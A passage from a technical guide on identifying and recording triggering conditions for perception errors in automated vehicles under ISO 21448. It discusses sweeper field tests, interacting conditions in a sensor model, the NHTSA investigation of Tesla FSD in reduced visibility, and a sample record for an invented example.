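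Xing and colleagues' field tests include two comparisons of this kind, although the team did not design them as such. When traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs, the vehicle behaved riskily. When the pedestrian also wore clothes similar in colour to the barrels, the vehicle only hesitated before braking. The similar colour did not make the outcome worse, so this comparison provides no evidence for including it in the description.

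In the other comparison, the vehicle hesitated when a traffic sign hid only the pedestrian's torso and behaved riskily when the sign also hid the legs. This suggests that the extent of the occlusion matters. Both comparisons are weak evidence because the published results do not include the number of runs for each condition.

### One combined entry or two

Some failures occur only when more than one condition is present. To examine these, Gansch and colleagues set two conditions at once in their two-sensor model, which uses constructed probabilities. They compared the method to cut-set analysis in fault trees, which is used to find combinations of events that together produce a failure.

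In low traffic, heavy occlusion multiplies the miss rate by 3.95 compared with no occlusion. Without occlusion, high traffic density multiplies it by 8.13 compared with low density. (The factor of 9.64 given earlier for dense traffic also includes the occlusion that traffic causes.) Both conditions together multiply the miss rate by 32.1, which is 3.95 × 8.13. Occlusion therefore multiplies the miss rate by the same factor in low and high traffic, so the two conditions do not interact on a ratio scale.

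The picture changes when we look at the number of misses. The model's probability tables give these rates:

| | Misses per 10,000 objects | Increase over nominal |
|---|---|---|
| No occlusion, low traffic (nominal) | 0.24 | – |
| Heavy occlusion alone | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| High traffic density alone | 1.92 | 1.68 |
| Both | 7.57 | 7.33 |

The two separate increases sum to 2.38, but the actual combined increase is 7.33, so about two-thirds of it occurs only when both conditions are present. This happens because the system has redundant sensors and each condition directly weakens a different one.

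The absolute rate matters more than the ratio when deciding between one entry and two, because acceptance criteria limit how often harm may occur. A large ratio can be harmless if the nominal rate is tiny. Suppose the detector may miss at most 2 objects per 10,000 in any condition, and occlusion and dense traffic each stay within that limit alone but exceed it together. The engineer should then record the combination as one entry. If the limit were 0.5 per 10,000, each condition would exceed it alone and need its own entry, with a note that the ratios multiply and that the combination needs its own test.

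How often the combination occurs also matters. Based on the same tables, about 6% of objects are heavily occluded in dense traffic, and these objects account for about 28% of all misses.

The ratio scale is more useful for predicting what a remedy will do. If the ratios multiply, removing the effect of heavy occlusion cuts the miss rate of heavily occluded objects to about a quarter in both low and high traffic. But it prevents about eight times as many misses per 10,000 objects in high traffic.

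Two other pairs of conditions in the model behave differently. The table gives each miss rate as a multiple of the rate when both conditions are at their reference values, which are normal size, no occlusion, close distance and low traffic.

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Expected if ratios multiply | Expected if increases add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy occlusion, high traffic density | 3.95 | 8.13 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 11.1 |
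| Small object, heavy occlusion | 4.92 | 5.90 | 9.72 | 29.0 | 9.8 |
| Far object, high traffic density | 0.76 | 2.91 | 23.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Small size and heavy occlusion both weaken the first sensor. In absolute terms, the increase in misses when they occur together is nearly the sum of their separate increases, and no greater, so two separate entries describe the combination well if each condition matters alone. Comparing only the ratios would suggest a strong interaction, because 9.72 is far below 29.0.

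Distance and traffic density need to be recorded together, whichever scale is used. In low traffic, the miss rate is slightly lower for far objects than for close ones, so changing only distance from the nominal state would not show that distance matters. In high traffic, moving from close to far raises the miss rate from 2.91 to 23.0 times the nominal rate.

Measuring such effects in recordings would take a lot of data. At 7.57 misses per 10,000 objects, the engineer would need about 13,000 independent objects in the combined condition to expect ten misses, and more than 400,000 in the nominal state. It is easier to measure each sensor's miss rate separately and calculate the system's rate from those, but this requires checking whether the sensors' errors are independent once the known conditions are fixed.

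### What belongs in the trigger

A description may also be too long because it mixes conditions that cause the error with conditions that make the error dangerous. Two questions help to separate them. Does the condition change what the sensors receive? Does it affect whether the vehicle's mistake leads to harm? For a car that fails to brake and relies on a camera, the answers might be:

| | Affects whether failing to brake leads to harm | Does not affect this |
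|---|---|---|
| Changes the camera image | An obstacle in the lane | The obstacle's colour |
| Does not change the camera image | Worn tyres | The colour of the car's seats |

A condition that triggers a perception error must change what the sensors receive, so worn tyres belong in the assessment of severity rather than in the trigger. The obstacle's colour could be part of the trigger, but only a test can show whether it is.

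Some conditions both trigger a perception error and make its consequences more severe. In the wet-road example, water on the asphalt creates headlight reflections and also lengthens the braking distance. The engineer should record the reflections as the trigger and include the longer braking distance in the severity assessment. Otherwise, a fix for the reflections may seem to solve the whole problem.

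Xing and colleagues instead use an ontology, a structured list of concepts and the relations between them. It describes each triggering condition by its source, the stage of perception it affects, and its effect. In their account of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the source was a white trailer against a bright sky, the stage was the extraction of features from the image, and the effect was a missed detection.

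The ontology distinguishes two ways an error can arise. Dense fog degrades the signal before the recognition software receives it. The image of a pedestrian who blends into the background may be good but lack the features the software needs. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since a better sensor may help with fog, while more varied training images may help with the pedestrian. The ontology's relations can also describe combinations, such as rainwater and sunlight together making a road reflective.

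The two questions keep severity out of the trigger, and the ontology adds a proposed mechanism to it. Using both takes little effort, but neither shows that a condition causes errors. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that every condition is valid. They assign the stage by reasoning from how sensors work and assume the worst case for each property. An engineer can check the stage by correcting one module's output at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with injected and real faults.

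### From missed detection to hazardous behaviour

Xing and colleagues tested the last link, from a condition to the vehicle's behaviour, on an automated road sweeper. The sweeper used a camera to recognise pedestrians and cyclists and two LiDAR sensors to find kerbs and other obstacles, but did not combine their data. The team generated 87 potential triggering conditions from seven sources, such as rain, leaves and pedestrians, and chose 20 to test on a campus road.

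| Result | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| Near collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 |
| Hesitation before braking for a pedestrian | 5 |
| Unintended behaviour without a hazard | 2 |
| No reported effect | 5 |

The six cases of risky behaviour show why a detector's error rate is not enough. When the camera failed to recognise a pedestrian, the LiDAR still detected an obstacle but treated it as stationary. The sweeper then steered around the person instead of stopping, which is dangerous if the person starts walking. A vehicle with a different fusion method might have stopped, so the same camera error could be harmless in that vehicle.

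The billboard and a pile of rubbish beside the road were the two conditions that led to no hazard. They changed the sweeper's behaviour but did not meet the vehicle-level criterion for this vehicle in these scenes. The engineer should keep them as potential triggering conditions if they could be dangerous in another scene, for example one where braking for a billboard could cause a rear-end collision.

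The results also show how easily a record becomes ambiguous. The list of tests describes condition T20 as a cloth covering the kerb, but the discussion of results describes it as a thin rod sticking out into the road, which is T19 in the list. A reader therefore cannot tell which object caused one of the two near collisions. A photograph and a full description beside each result would have prevented this.

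The entry should also state how long the errors last, since long gaps in detection are more dangerous than brief ones. The engineer can inject error sequences of different lengths into a vehicle simulation to find the shortest one that leads to a collision, then check how often the condition produces sequences at least that long.

### Recording early or after confirmation

An engineer can record a suspected condition as "potential" right away or wait until tests confirm it. ISO 21448 supports early recording to some extent, since the heading of Clause 7 refers to potential triggering conditions. The standard also treats foreseeable direct misuse as a potential triggering condition before anyone has established its effect.

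The main argument for recording a condition early is that people cannot test or watch for it if they have never heard of it. Confirmation can take months, and the engineer who noticed the slice may have moved to another project by then. An early entry also lets the fleet team start labelling the condition in new recordings, which makes later tests easier.

The argument for waiting to record a potential condition is that proposing one takes much less effort than evaluating it. Xing and colleagues generated 87 from seven sources for one slow vehicle, and they acknowledge that not all such conditions deserve attention. Fifteen of the 20 they tested had some effect, but they chose typical conditions, so the share among the other 67 may be lower. A long list can make the important entries hard to find. People may also treat an unconfirmed entry as an established cause and buy training data for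 it.

Recording a condition early is the better choice if the status of each entry limits how people can use it. A potential condition is enough to justify more tests, extra monitoring or a temporary restriction of the function, but not to lift a restriction or support a claim that a remedy has removed the cause. Each potential entry also needs an owner and a date for the next decision, because otherwise it can keep that status permanently when nobody intends to investigate the problem.

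### "Reduced visibility" in an American investigation

A current investigation shows both the value and the limits of a broad description. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system, after four crashes in reduced visibility. The causes of the reduced visibility included sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one crash, the car killed a pedestrian.

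NHTSA had identified nine crashes by 18 March 2026, when it upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA, 2026). The alleged defect is that FSD's degradation detection system fails to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver appropriately.

"Reduced visibility" meets some of the five criteria much better than others:

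- **Intervention:** The crashes do not isolate the effect of visibility. NHTSA looked for crashes in poor visibility, so it is no surprise that they share this condition. A test would compare the same scenes with and without glare, fog or dust.

- **Narrower descriptions:** These may well explain the crashes better. Glare can overexpose part of an image, while fog lowers contrast with distance. Tesla's own analysis found that an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. This hints at different causes, but the update may also have been too weak or too slow to help in the other six.

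- **Broader descriptions:** The regulator has a good reason to group the conditions, because the alleged defect concerns the warning and not only the detection of objects. If the system fails to notice poor images whatever makes them poor, separate entries for glare, fog and dust would obscure a common weakness.

- **Recognition by others:** The definition in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) makes this difficult. It covers circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that prevent the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. The same fog could therefore count as reduced visibility for one software version and not for the next. The definition is also partly circular as a causal explanation, because it includes the failure it would have to explain.

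- **Hazardous behaviour:** The evidence is strongest here. NHTSA found additional crashes in Tesla's responses in which the system did not notice the degraded state or warned the driver too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The description is therefore suitable for opening an investigation but too broad to record as a single triggering condition in a safety analysis. A regulator that started with "dense fog" would have missed the glare crashes. A broad search was especially useful because, according to NHTSA, limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented crashes from being identified uniformly and may have led to under-reporting.

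In its July 2026 information request, NHTSA begins to narrow the condition by asking Tesla for the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in fog, smoke and glare, along with the same distances in clear, well-lit conditions. It also asks for measurements of severity, such as visibility range or fog density. The clear-condition distances would provide a reference value and the severity measurements would provide measurable boundaries, both of which the broad description lacks. Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026.

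With such data, an engineer could record glare, fog and dust as separate potential triggering conditions and link them to one suspected insufficiency in the degradation detection system. If all three produce late warnings at a similar loss of image contrast, the engineer could replace them with a single entry for a measured loss of contrast. If only glare produces late warnings, the engineer can drop fog and dust as potential triggering conditions for that insufficiency.

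### A filled-in record

In the invented coat example, 400 simulated scenes had a dark background. In these, the detector missed 64 pedestrians only when they wore the dark coat and 12 only when they wore the pale one. By the formula for paired tests, the miss rate was 13 percentage points higher with the dark coat, with a 95% interval from 8.9 to 17.1.

The record lists open questions beside the result so that a later reader does not mistake them for settled ones. It also lists the events that require a retest.

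| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Triggering condition under ISO 21448:2022 |
| Condition | Pedestrian in a coat reflecting less than 10% of light, in front of a similarly dark background, on an unlit street at night, 20 to 40 metres away |
| Reference value | The same pedestrian, place and light, with a coat reflecting more than 50% |
| Model version | Detector weights 4.2, confidence threshold 0.5, production camera and exposure software 1.8 |
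| Effect | 13 percentage points more pedestrians missed (95% interval 8.9 to 17.1) |
| Tests passed | Simulation, as above; edited photographs, 10 points more than the sham edit (5 to 15); track, first detection 9 metres closer to the dummy (6 to 12) |
| Path to hazardous behaviour | With the recorded miss sequences injected, the car braked too late in 11 of 60 simulated approaches with the dark coat and in none of 60 with the pale coat |
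| Rivals excluded | Darkness alone, because both coats appeared in the same light; labelling errors, because people labelled the coats; rendering errors as the whole explanation, because edited photographs and track runs also showed the effect |
| Rivals open | Dark trousers may contribute; the weakness may lie in the camera's exposure or in the detector's training |
| Limits of the description | Effect below 20 metres undecided; no effect found on lit streets; pale coats against pale walls not affected |
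| Report under ISO/PAS 8800 | Miss-rate requirement not met in this condition; vehicle team informed |
| Events that force a retest | New detector weights or confidence threshold; a change to the camera, windscreen or exposure software; a change to sensor fusion or braking; an extension of the operational design domain; a cluster of similar misses outside the described condition |
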